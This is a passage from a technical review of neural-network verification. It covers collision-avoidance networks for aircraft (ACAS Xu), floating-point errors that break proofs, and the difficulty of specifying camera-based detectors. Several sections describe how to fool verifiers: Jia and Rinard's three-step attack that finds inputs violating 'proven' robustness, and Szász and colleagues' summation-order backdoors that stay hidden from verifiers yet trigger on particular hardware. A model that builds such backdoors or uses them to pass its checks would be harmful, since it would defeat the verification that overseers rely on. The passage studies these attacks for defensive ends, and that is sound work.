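Like Jia and Rinard, Bak and Tran use rounding so that they only have to run the networks. However, they round the state of the encounter (the relative position, the ownship's heading and the two speeds) and calculate the network's inputs from the rounded state. The aircraft still move continuously.

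The search begins with the near mid-air collisions, where the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart and τ is 0. The first attempt divided these states in steps of 500 feet for position, 100 feet per second for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading. This gives four squares for position, 11 ranges for the ownship's speed, 12 for the intruder's and 240 for the heading. There are also five possible previous advisories and two cases for altitude, since the aircraft are either already at the same altitude or still converging. Multiplying these counts gives 1,267,200 partitions.

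For each partition, the program calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the last advisory. It then runs the networks on the rounded states in that region and discards the states where no network would have given that advisory. It repeats this for the remaining states, going back one second at a time. If no states remain, the system can't reach that partition. If the search gets back to a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a near mid-air collision.

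Such an encounter might depend on the rounding, so Bak and Tran replay it with the original networks. If the aircraft stay apart, they halve the rounding steps and search again. They prove that this procedure eventually ends with either a proof that the rounded system has no collisions or a collision in the original one.

### The collisions it found

The first search found encounters that also failed with the original networks, usually in less than a minute. The table lists four failures from this and later searches. Readers can calculate the last column from the starting positions and speeds that Bak and Tran published.

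| Case | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Closest distance if both had flown straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late turn | 140 | 1,113 | about 490 feet |
| Tail chase | 114 | 1,100 | about 4,300 feet |
| Fast ownship | 964 | 1,198 | about 4,700 feet |
| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | about 75 feet |

In the tail chase, the intruder comes from behind at about ten times the ownship's speed. The ownship is already left of the intruder's path and moving away from it. When the intruder is 54,540 feet away, the system advises a weak right turn. Over the next 54 seconds, the ownship turns right by almost 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path, and the aircraft end up 254 feet apart. Without the system, they would have missed each other by most of a mile.

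The system also appears to have caused the collision with the fast ownship. At the start of that encounter, the aircraft were 75 seconds from losing vertical separation. If both had flown straight, they would have passed each other after 39 seconds and been about ten miles apart by the time they reached the same altitude. Instead, the system advised right turns for 70 seconds, and the aircraft were 498.5 feet apart when τ reached 0, just under the 500-foot limit.

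In the other two cases, the aircraft were on a collision course from the start, and the system failed to prevent the collision. Bak and Tran suggest that extending the system's range beyond 60,760 feet could fix the late turn. The range may not be the main problem, though, because the ownship flies nearly 8,000 feet after the first advisory, which should be enough to avoid an intruder flying straight.

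In the case with the slow intruder, Bak and Tran think a jump in one of the network's inputs probably caused the collision. This input, the angle θ to the intruder, runs from −180 to 180 degrees, and both ends of the range mean "directly behind". As the intruder passed behind the ownship, θ jumped from one end to the other, and the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" even though the encounter had hardly changed.

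### A proof for fast aircraft

Many of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With rounding steps of 250 feet and 50 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million cases. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and smaller steps led them to the collision at 964.1 feet per second.

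They also tested the fixed speeds that Julian and Kochenderfer had used, 200 and 185 feet per second. The rounded system was safe at those speeds too, and the proof took 60.6 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors. That is at most about two CPU-hours, compared with 227 for the smaller HorizontalCAS networks.

These proofs apply to the rounded system. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, object that rounding replaces the system one wants to verify with a surrogate. A manufacturer could answer this by installing the rounding on the aircraft, and Bak and Tran suggest that this might make the system easier to certify. A second gap would remain, because Bak and Tran's analysis checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less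 than half a second. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time. Neither gap affects the collisions they found, since those occurred in the original system.

### What random simulation finds

Bak and Tran tested whether simulation could have found the same problems. Under their five assumptions, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters each for aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 for aircraft whose altitudes were converging.

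| | Same altitude | Converging altitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe encounters per 1.5 million | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in any unsafe simulation | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship found by the backward search | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

A single batch of simulations would probably have revealed that the system can fail when both aircraft are at the same altitude, but most batches with converging altitudes would have contained no failures. The simulations were also misleading about when the system fails. In the unsafe encounters at the same altitude, the ownship flew at 133.4 feet per second on average and the intruder at 997.8. (One sentence in the paper swaps these two figures.) No intruder in these encounters flew slower than 927.6 feet per second, which is faster than an airliner normally cruises. The backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at only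 390.1 feet per second, so an engineer relying on the simulations might have wrongly concluded that only extremely fast intruders are dangerous.

### A property that does imply safety

Proofs about single advisories can rule out collisions if the property comes from a proof about how the aircraft move. Teuber and colleagues developed a general method for this, which they explain with the example of one car following another. A state is safe if the rear car still has enough room to brake. The rear car may always brake, but it may accelerate only if it will still have enough room to brake when the controller next runs. If a network follows this rule in every safe state, each safe state leads to another, so cars that start in one never collide. The rule concerns only one run of the network, so a verifier can check it as an open-loop property.

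For aircraft, the team used a rule that earlier researchers had proved safe for climb and descend advisories. They checked it on eight vertical collision-avoidance networks, for intruders in level flight. Two of the networks obey the rule, which proves that their advisories, other than "clear of conflict", are safe with no time limit. The other six each break the rule in 5,259 to 49,428 separate regions of inputs. In one example, a network reversed a climb advisory to a descent, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later. A less thorough search also found failures in the two safe networks when the intruder was climbing or descending.

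This test is stricter than Bak and Tran's in that it covers every state from which the aircraft could still avoid a collision, including any that an encounter starting at long range could not reach. Some of the violations may therefore never occur in flight.

### Would the table have done better?

Bak and Tran's title says the neural network compression is unsafe, but they didn't run the lookup table on the encounters they found. Their results therefore don't show whether the networks introduced these failures or copied them from the table. Like the 2017 proofs, these results concern only the early prototype.

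In the slow-intruder case, the fault seems to be in the networks rather than the table. The table was calculated from a model of the encounter in which −180 and 180 degrees are the same direction, so its costs should be the same at both angles. A network has to learn this from examples and may get it slightly wrong. In the other three cases, the fault could be in either the table or the networks.

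Tables can fail too. Teuber and colleagues note that earlier researchers had shown the original proposal for ACAS X to be unsafe. In *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems*, Romani de Oliveira, Matsumoto and colleagues (2023) tested ACAS sXu, the table-based version for small drones, in crowded airspace. They simulated four aircraft at the same altitude in an area about 20 kilometres across, in 122,416 different arrangements. In 4.1% of these, two aircraft came closer than the required 2,000 feet. This is not a collision rate, since the limit for a near mid-air collision is only 500 feet. But the closed-loop proofs described above all involve a single intruder, so they don't cover traffic like this.

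### Reducing risk or excluding collisions

Regulators have never required a collision-avoidance system to prevent every collision. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe such a system as the last of three layers of protection, after the planning of routes and altitudes and the work of air traffic controllers and pilots. (This is a different Katz from the one who developed Reluplex.) Regulators require TCAS even though, by estimates from earlier modelling, about an eighth of the risk of a mid-air collision remains when one of the two aircraft carries it.

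By this standard, the ACAS Xu networks do well even in Bak and Tran's simulations. If two aircraft start about 62,000 feet apart at random angles and fly straight, the chance that they pass within 500 feet of each other is roughly 0.26%. In 1.5 million simulations, that would be almost 3,900 collisions, or perhaps 3,000 if the distance is checked only once a second. With the system there were 17, so it prevented more than 99% of the collisions under ideal conditions.

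Bak and Tran object that this way of measuring risk hides collisions that the system itself causes. A system that prevents 3,000 collisions and causes ten gets almost the same score as one that prevents 3,000 and causes none. To the people on board, and probably to a regulator, turning into the path of an intruder that the aircraft would have missed is a different kind of failure from not turning in time. Simulations can count the two kinds separately by running each encounter with and without the system, but they can't show that the system never causes a collision.

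Bak and Tran also accept that no system can guarantee safety against every intruder, since a faster aircraft that deliberately chases the ownship will catch it. A proof of closed-loop safety therefore always needs limits on what the intruder can do. The model used to compute the table has no such sharp limits. It penalizes alerts as well as collisions, so the table may allow a very unlikely collision to avoid many unnecessary turns. A reachability analysis counts that collision as a failure, however unlikely.

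Julian and Kochenderfer lowered the penalty for alerts, recalculated the table and retrained the HorizontalCAS networks to meet the stricter standard. The new networks were provably safe even if both aircraft deviated from their expected turn rates by up to 0.2 degrees a second, but they gave more alerts. None of these proofs covers a pilot who has stopped trusting the system and ignores an advisory.

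## Can a verified network still fail when it runs?

Most of the proofs described so far treat the network as a function on real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. A computer keeps only a fixed number of digits and rounds after almost every operation, so the program on the aircraft computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof. The verifier is also a program, so it may round its own calculations and may contain bugs that no theorem about its algorithm rules out.

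### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which means a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The common single-precision format keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216 (2²⁴), but not 16,777,217. In single precision, therefore:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In the first line, the computer rounds 16,777,217 down to 16,777,216, and the 1 disappears. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits and gives 1 both times, but it loses the 1 in the same way at 2⁵³.

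Every node in a network adds up many products. In exact arithmetic their order makes no difference, but a computer rounds as it adds, so a different order can give a different sum. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs the program handles at once. On parallel hardware it can change from one run to the next. The resulting errors are usually tiny, but they can change the advisory when the two best scores are almost equal.

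### The safeguards in Reluplex

Katz and colleagues knew that rounding could make Reluplex's results wrong. After every 5,000 pivots, their program recalculated the basic variables by putting the current values of the non-basic variables into the original equations. If the differences between the recalculated values and the ones in use added up to more than 10⁻⁶, the program rebuilt its current equations from the original ones in a short series of pivots. Most experiments needed no more than two of these repairs.

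These safeguards still did not guarantee soundness. The rebuilding also uses rounded numbers, and an error below the threshold can still change the result of a close comparison. For example, if rounding pushes a variable's lower bound just above its upper bound, Reluplex discards a branch that may contain a counterexample. Such an error is harder to notice than the false counterexamples for property 2, because an UNSAT answer provides no input to run through the network.

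### Inputs that break a verified network

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed how to find inputs that violate a property a verifier had reported as proven, a year before they proposed rounding the inputs of collision-avoidance networks. They trained small image classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. The verifier was MIPVerify, which is complete in theory and uses the optimisation program Gurobi for the search. The property was local robustness to changes of at most 0.1 per pixel for digits or 2/255 for photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

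The attack has three steps:

1. Darken an image until MIPVerify can only just prove the network robust around it. Reducing the brightness by another ten-millionth of the original makes the proof fail.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted variation of this image for which the correct answer has the smallest lead.
3. Make random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to the pixels, and keep those that reduce the lead when the real program runs.

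Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each collection and on five programs that implement the same network, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics processors. They found a violation in 82 of the 320 cases. The worst program uses a fast method with larger rounding errors, and it failed in half of its 64 cases. The others each failed in 8 to 18 cases. In 18 cases the third step was unnecessary, because the program already misclassified the image from the second step.

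The attack searches for images at the very edge of what the verifier can prove, so these figures don't measure how often an ordinary image would cause a failure. But a proof is supposed to cover every input, including those an attacker picks. Jia and Rinard reject adding a safety margin, such as proving robustness up to 0.1 and claiming it only up to 0.09999, because nobody has shown how large the verifier's error can get.

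An attacker who also supplies the network can make the error matter much more. Jia and Rinard demonstrated this on CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses bound propagation, which calculates limits for each layer in turn. Its limits are loose enough to provide a margin against the first attack. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones.

Jia and Rinard built a network with a node that stays just barely inactive for every permitted input. The network compares this node's value with a constant of 10⁻⁷. CROWN correctly determines that all the earlier nodes are always active and merges their layers into one equation. The running program, however, calculates the layers one after another and rounds differently. For some inputs, rounding alone raises the node's value above 10⁻⁷ and changes the answer. Jia and Rinard found such inputs for all five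 programs. This is a risk for anyone who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an outside supplier.

### Networks that recognise the computer they run on

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two ways of misleading a verifier. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network that triggers numerical errors inside the verifier. When Szász and colleagues tested it again, eight verifier set-ups returned a result, and three of those missed the planted fault. According to them, the trick works only on verifiers that use some form of optimisation program.

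One attack works even if the verifier makes no numerical error. It added a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the network's answers, to a digit classifier with an accuracy of 98.11%. A detector node adds up fixed numbers and activates the backdoor if the sum has a certain value. Accuracy then falls to 0.11%.

The hardest of these detectors adds 512 ones, then adds a very large number (2²⁴ or 2⁵³, depending on the precision) and subtracts it. A computer that follows this order gets 512, the exact answer. If a computer starts with the large number instead, rounding discards every 1 and the result is 0, which activates the backdoor.

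Szász and colleagues ran the networks with order detectors in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, two kinds of processor, and batches of one or ten images. They also ran eight verifiers on the networks, in ten set-ups.

| Detector | Exact sum | Environments that activated the backdoor | Verifier set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | All with the targeted precision | 10 of 10 |
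| Order, easy | 15 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order, medium | 2 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hard | 512 | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

With the easy order detector, the network gave wrong answers when PyTorch ran it on a graphics processor one image at a time, but correct answers when it processed images in batches of ten. A buyer who tested the network in batches of ten would have missed the errors.

The verifiers' success with that detector is only limited reassurance, because its exact sum also activates the backdoor, so a verifier can catch it without considering how the deployed program rounds. With the medium and hard detectors, the network behaves well in exact real arithmetic. A verifier can correctly prove that network robust, but the proof does not apply to the running program.

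No environment activated the hard backdoor. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should find it anyway, because it is very difficult to list all the orders a complex system might use. That is a fair demand to make of a proof, but the backdoor is weak evidence of danger in practice. An ordinary trained network is unlikely to contain such a carefully balanced sum by accident. For a manufacturer that trains its own ACAS Xu networks, a near tie between the scores of two advisories is a more realistic concern.

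### Finding bugs with hidden counterexamples

In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, reported that it had proved every property in a set about vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network. No other tool found a counterexample, but the results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, make such errors easier to catch by training networks for which they already know a counterexample. They start from random inputs with random labels. For half of these, they choose a point near a corner of the permitted region around the input and train the network to give the wrong answer there. At the same time, they run adversarial attacks throughout the region and train the network to give the right answer wherever an attack leads. The two aims conflict, so the team made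 two adjustments:

- The wrong answer only has to win by a small margin, which makes the counterexample less conspicuous.
- The network trains on the attacks from the last 300 rounds, because otherwise it forgets how to resist the earlier ones.

After training, Zhou and colleagues ran much stronger attacks and discarded every counterexample the attacks found. Of 260 planted counterexamples, 206 remained, in 26 networks. Half of the inputs have no planted counterexample, so a developer can't assume that every property is false.

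Three of the four verifiers they tested claimed to have proved properties that were false:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each block of neighbouring values with its average. In one network with nine hidden counterexamples, both tools "proved" all nine properties in one of their two search modes.
- The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 29 of 30 false properties across three networks. Its developers suspected the connection to Gurobi but did not find the exact cause.

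PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims, although neither could handle the vision transformers.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed together because they used the same library for calculating bounds. It assumed that the blocks in average pooling never overlap, and in these networks they did. The developers have since fixed it. Comparing the two tools would not have revealed the bug, since their agreement came from shared code.

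No verifier made a false claim about the networks that had only ordinary convolutional or fully connected layers and ReLUs. This is encouraging for ACAS Xu, whose networks use fully connected layers and ReLUs. But the verifiers had only 100 seconds per question and often gave no answer, so they had fewer chances to make a false claim.

### Wrong answers in competition

The annual competition now includes questions of this kind. In 2026 it had 60 from SoundnessBench and 100 made from logical formulas with known answers, half of them satisfiable. Ladner and colleagues report 1,135 answers in the main track that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A new tool, Agate, produced 955 of these, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, five other tools had 28 between them, and the remaining five of the 13 tools had none.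 These totals don't separate false proofs from badly reported counterexamples, so they don't show how often the tools gave false proofs.

Vibecheck, which came second, was one of the tools with no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. Its clean record is a good sign, but for most questions it means only that no other tool produced a counterexample to one of Vibecheck's proofs. SobolBox searches for the highest and lowest outputs by sampling and returns UNSAT if it finds no violation, without attempting a proof. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

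On the ACAS Xu benchmark, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck all reached the same totals as the leading tools in earlier years. PyRAT calculates bounds by a different method, so a shared bug is unlikely to explain the agreement.

Rounding also makes it hard to tell which answers are wrong. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that missed the required limits by a small tolerance. Two contradictory answers could then both be correct, because one tool could prove the exact property while another found a violation of the relaxed one. Since 2026, the input must satisfy its limits exactly, and the organisers calculate the output with a fixed version of a standard program. If that output misses the required limits by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that answered UNSAT on the basis of that result. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge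 that the fixed program rounds too, so in the closest cases the verdict still depends on how the network is run.

### Rounding outwards

A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. The resulting interval is wider than necessary but certain to contain the exact value. DeepPoly, which Damour and colleagues used for ACAS Xu, rounds this way.

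The verifier's interval may still miss the value that the deployed program calculates. If a verifier adds the 512 ones first in the hard detector, it never has to round, and both limits of its interval are exactly 512. A computer that adds in another order can get 0. Szász and colleagues prove that outward rounding covers the result of a program with a fixed order of operations if the verifier uses the same order and precision. Without a fixed order, the verifier would have to find the order with the most extreme result. Sorting the numbers by size does not always find it, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the problem is NP-hard.

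Such a guarantee applies only to one particular program. Jia and Rinard point out that switching to a faster convolution method or a lower-precision chip would either invalidate the proof or require a new analysis. An aircraft computer that always runs the same code on the same processor suits this approach better than a graphics processor.

Outward rounding is in use, with limits. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the developers of PyRAT say that it maintains floating-point soundness. In 2026 they claimed this only for ordinary processors, although PyRAT can also use graphics processors for large networks. Anyone who relies on the result still has to trust that the verifier's code is correct and that its arithmetic matches the deployed program's.

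### Exact arithmetic and proof certificates

Calculating with exact fractions removes the verifier's rounding errors, but it is slow. Jia and Rinard add that the preparatory steps, such as calculating bounds for each node, would also have to be exact. In 2020 they knew of no neural-network verifier that did this, and no deep-learning library that could run a network exactly. The leading tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, still uses 32-bit or 64-bit floating point. Even an exact proof would apply to the network on real numbers, so it would not account for rounding in the deployed program.

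Another option, which takes less computation, is to let a fast verifier search with rounded numbers and record a proof for a second program to check. Zhou and colleagues mention work by Isac and colleagues (2022) on verifiers that produce such proofs, called proof certificates. For the earlier simplex example with u = v + w, the certificate needs only the equation and the three bounds, and the checker does a single addition. For a search with splits, the certificate lists every split and gives a contradiction for each branch. The checker does not have to search, so it can be a short program that uses exact fractions.

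Certificates can be very long. Reluplex needed over half a million splits for property 6, and a certificate recording them all would have about as many branches. Zhou and colleagues also note that the existing method works with only one verifier. Research on certificates is growing, but the 2026 competition did not require them, and Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal.

With a certificate, the user no longer has to trust the verifier's search, but still has to trust the checker and the translation of the network and property into equations. A checker that built its own equations from the network file could expose the false assumption behind the average-pooling bug, while one that accepted the verifier's equations would confirm a proof about the wrong network.

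### Networks that avoid rounding errors

Developers can also change the network so that rounding no longer makes the program differ from the proof. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the total is not too large to store. Jia and Rinard describe a version of this idea for programs that use floating point. For example, if every value entering a layer is a multiple of 0.1 and every weight is a multiple of 0.01, the exact sum is a multiple of 0.001. If the program's error is at most 0.0004, rounding the result to the nearest multiple of 0.001 recovers the exact sum, so the program agrees with the proof whatever the order of addition.

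Networks with such coarse values are called quantized. The most extreme form is the binarized network, in which the weights and the values passed between layers can only be 1 or −1. Jia and Rinard say that verifiers for binarized networks are both sound and complete, but that researchers have studied robust training much less for these networks than for ordinary ones.

Coarser values may also reduce accuracy. The 2026 competition includes three largely binarized networks that recognise traffic signs. Two keep a few ordinary weights and reach 96% and 95% accuracy on German signs, while the fully binary one reaches 82%. The fully binary network also uses smaller images, so binarization may not explain the whole difference. For quantized networks, the user still has to trust the verifier and make sure the deployed program follows the rounding rule.

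A manufacturer could check a network with few inputs more directly. If the system rounds its inputs to a grid, as Jia and Rinard proposed, the manufacturer could run the final program on every point on the grid, using the aircraft's own computer. If the program always adds in the same order, it will give the same outputs in flight, including any rounding errors.

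## What can be proved when nobody can write the specification?

The ACAS Xu properties all set limits on measured quantities, such as the angle to the intruder. A car's pedestrian detector takes the colour values of pixels as input, and the most important property to prove is that it outputs "pedestrian" for every image that shows one. The postcondition is a simple inequality on the network's outputs, but the precondition must cover all images that show a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to define that set with a formula over pixels.

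### The regress argument

Several researchers have argued that this difficulty comes with the task. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, remarks that if we could write down when a picture shows a dog, we probably wouldn't need a neural network. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, make the same point about stop signs and cite Seshia and Sadigh, who argued in 2016 that writing such a property formally may be impossible. Applied to pedestrians, the argument runs as follows:

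1. To prove that the network detects every pedestrian, a verifier needs a precise definition of the images that show one.
2. If a computer can apply the definition, a program can use it to decide whether any given image shows a pedestrian.
3. That program is itself a pedestrian detector. To trust it, we would have to know that its definition is right, which requires another definition.
4. If we did have a definition we trusted, we could install the program in the car and throw the network away.

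Nothing here is specific to neural networks. A detector that programmers had written by hand would lack a specification for the same reason.

A neural network can be useful even when a complete specification exists. The ACAS Xu lookup table completely defined the right advisory, but the developers still wanted a network because the table was too large. Similarly, a perfect detector that took an hour per image would be an excellent specification even though it would be too slow to use in a car, but nobody has such a detector.

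For many other programs, the specification is much easier to write than the program. A program that factors a large number is correct if the factors are prime and multiply to the original number, and a person can write that rule without knowing how to find the factors. A pedestrian detector is different because it has only two possible answers, so a program that could check the answer "pedestrian" could also do the detection itself.

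We could also define a set of images without a test for membership, which the argument assumes we need. We would describe a street with a pedestrian in it and calculate what the camera would record, so we would get images of pedestrians without having to recognise them. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, the 2019 proof about a camera's offset and viewing angle, used this method for a very simple scene. For a real street, the calculation would have to produce everything the camera might see.

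### What ACAS Xu had that a camera lacks

Properties are harder to write for a network that reads camera images than for ACAS Xu. Even for a small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, the network has 3,072 inputs, compared with five for ACAS Xu, and an expert cannot interpret a single pixel value on its own. The only reference answer for a street scene is one person's judgement of that one image.

The lack of meaningful inputs is probably the most serious of these differences. The ten properties from 2017 didn't define correct collision avoidance either. Property 3 only rules out one advisory in one kind of encounter, but it defines that kind of encounter exactly. No range of pixel values corresponds to "a pedestrian is straight ahead".

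Cordeiro and colleagues describe a related problem with what they call the data manifold, the set of inputs that a network will receive in operation. A good specification would cover only this set, because there is no reason to require any particular behaviour outside it. In most cases, however, the set has no precise mathematical definition, so researchers usually approximate it by small regions around the training examples.

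### Properties that leave the task undefined

A partial specification states something a correct network must do, but not what the correct answer is. For example, it could require a pedestrian detector to give the same answer for an image and its mirror image. This is an exact statement about pixels that covers every image without mentioning pedestrians, so the regress argument doesn't apply to it.

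Fairness is a well-known property of this kind. Xie and colleagues define a network that assesses people as fair if it gives the same output for any two inputs that differ only in a sensitive feature such as sex. A proof would cover every possible pair of such inputs, but it wouldn't show that the assessments are accurate or that the network doesn't infer the sensitive feature from other features.

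Global robustness needs no labels either. Every classifier has to change its answer somewhere, so Cordeiro and colleagues mention a weaker version that allows changes only where the network's confidence is low. The first version of VNN-LIB could not express such properties without special tools.

A useless network can satisfy all these properties. One that always outputs "pedestrian" treats mirror images alike, ignores every sensitive feature, is robust everywhere and detects every pedestrian. Partial specifications are therefore useful only when combined with some evidence that the network is right. If a network classifies one labelled image correctly, a proof of mirror symmetry shows that it also classifies the mirror image correctly, and a proof of local robustness shows the same for a whole neighbourhood of the original image.

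### The worth of local robustness

Most research has concentrated on local robustness, as *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) notes in presenting a system with a richer specification language. For images, local robustness concerns the neighbourhood of a picture that a person has labelled, in which no colour value differs from the original by more than a chosen radius.

The proven answer is correct only if the label is correct. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found test images in MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits, that look alike to both people and the network but have different labels. If someone has labelled a sloppy 1 as a 7, the network must also classify it as a 7 to pass verification.

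The neighbourhoods are extremely small compared with the space of possible images. Suppose an image has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, and the radius is 1/255, one step on the usual scale of 256 levels. Each value can then vary over an interval of length 2/255, unless it lies at the end of the scale. The share of the input cube that one proof covers is

(2/255)³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻⁶⁴⁶⁸

Proving robustness around 50,000 images would raise this to about 10⁻⁴⁶⁶³. But each neighbourhood contains 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, different images on the 256-level scale, which no amount of testing could cover.

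Volume is a poor measure of coverage, however, because almost every point in the cube is an image of random coloured noise that no camera would record. A proof could cover half the cube and miss every photograph. Multiplying the radius by ten multiplies the volume by 10³⁰⁷², but the larger neighbourhood may contain no additional photographs.

Counting the real, unseen images that the proofs cover is more informative. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* that neighbourhoods with a radius of 0.2 covered no MNIST test images. In their 2022 paper, the smallest distance between any two images of the same digit was well above 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition.

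A faster verifier wouldn't solve this problem. Shifting a pen stroke by a few pixels turns some pixels from black to white, which is a distance of 1. At a radius of 0.5, every neighbourhood already contains the uniformly grey image, so a network can't be robust at that radius around both a 1 and a 7. Neighbourhoods large enough to include another handwritten digit would therefore overlap.

Local robustness is better suited to the narrower purpose of ruling out tampering. If an attacker can change each colour value only slightly, a proof shows that no such change to this image would have altered the answer. A user could run the same check on a new, unlabelled image, but it would show only that the answer is stable, not that it is right.

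### A generator in place of the camera

Requirements for a whole vehicle are often easier to write than requirements for its detector. For example, "the car stops at least two metres from any person" refers to positions and speeds rather than pixels. Proving it requires a model of how those positions lead to the images the network receives.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) describes such a model, learned for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. (Sydney Katz led this study; Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.) A network receives images from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. A fixed formula turns these into a steering angle. The team wanted to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards the centre.

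They replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images, a second network learns to tell them apart from real ones, and the generator learns to make this harder. The generator takes p, θ and two latent variables, which account for differences between images taken from the same position, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Joining the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, which a verifier can handle much like an ACAS Xu network.

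The study proceeded in these steps:

1. Record 10,000 images from a flight simulator along a 200-metre stretch of runway, and reduce them to 8 × 16 grey pixels.
2. Train a GAN on them, then train a simpler ReLU network to imitate its generator.
3. Divide the possible values of p and θ into 16,384 cells. For each cell, find the smallest and largest steering angle that any generated image could cause.
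4. Calculate which cells the aircraft could reach next, as in the reachability analyses of ACAS Xu.

The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, provided its heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive for some starting states near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where the aircraft may not have time to turn. For starting positions across the runway with heading errors below ten degrees, the reachable set shrank to a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and then stopped changing.

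The team stresses that the proof covers only images the generator can produce. With four inputs, these images form at most a four-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space, so a real image will almost never lie exactly on it. To see how close the surface comes, the team used a verifier to find the generated image nearest to each training image. This is a sensible measure, but it provides little evidence about images from another runway, or from the same runway in rain.

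The team also narrowed the set after seeing their first verification results. The generator often produced images with visible faults when a latent variable was near −1 or 1, so they cut the range to ±0.8, which removed 36% of the latent space. They report that the cut barely affected the distances to the training images, so it was probably justified. But it changed the specification in response to the network's results, much as the reinterpretation of property 2 did for ACAS Xu.

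Simplifying the images also helped. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the original colour images were 200 × 360 pixels, or 216,000 values, compared with 128 values in the version the team verified.

### Better models of what the camera sees

Later studies disagree about how much variation a model should include. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) describes a model that produces exactly one image for each state, which avoids the unrealistic variation that latent variables can introduce. The researchers tested it on a braking system in a driving simulator and on three simple control tasks. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, object that such a model leaves out the changes in the environment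 that make camera-based systems hard to verify.

Their own model uses latent variables that stand for physical quantities, such as the lighting. A user can therefore say which conditions a proof covers, while a range of ±0.8 for a GAN's latent variable has no clear meaning. The model reproduced images it had not seen in training more accurately than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters. The proof allows the conditions to change at every step, so it also covers lighting that flickers in ways real lighting would not. It is still valid, but the extra cases make it harder to complete.

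Akinwande and colleagues tested their verification method on emergency braking. For a version with grey images and a GAN, an earlier verifier had left 38% of the starting states undecided, and the new method decided all of them. For the colour version, which had no previously reported results, it decided over 80% with the new model. A state counts as decided even if the method found an unsafe run from it, so these figures don't give the share of states that are safe. The researchers trained the model on simulated images, and they say the guarantee holds for a real system only as far as the model is faithful to it.

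There is less need to learn a model if a program draws the scene from simple shapes. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) calculates bounds on every pixel's value from how each object moves and turns. The test tasks were CartPole, Pendulum and Acrobot, which, unlike a street, can be described briefly as a few moving rods and joints.

### Another network as the specification

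Xie and colleagues use a second network to supply the missing definition. In their example, one network steers a car and another, the specification network, recognises stop signs. The property to verify is "if the specification network detects a stop sign, the steering network must brake". A verifier can join the two networks and search for an image that breaks the rule.

They suggest that developers train their own specification networks, researchers share them in public collections, or regulators publish them as a reference. Developers should use different training data, and preferably a different design, so that the two networks don't make the same mistakes.

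For their experiments, Xie and colleagues extended the verifier Marabou and ran 2,200 tasks on MNIST and on ten types of German traffic signs. The networks were tiny, with one to three hidden layers of 5 to 35 ReLUs each. They tested three properties:

| Property | Handwritten digits | Traffic signs |
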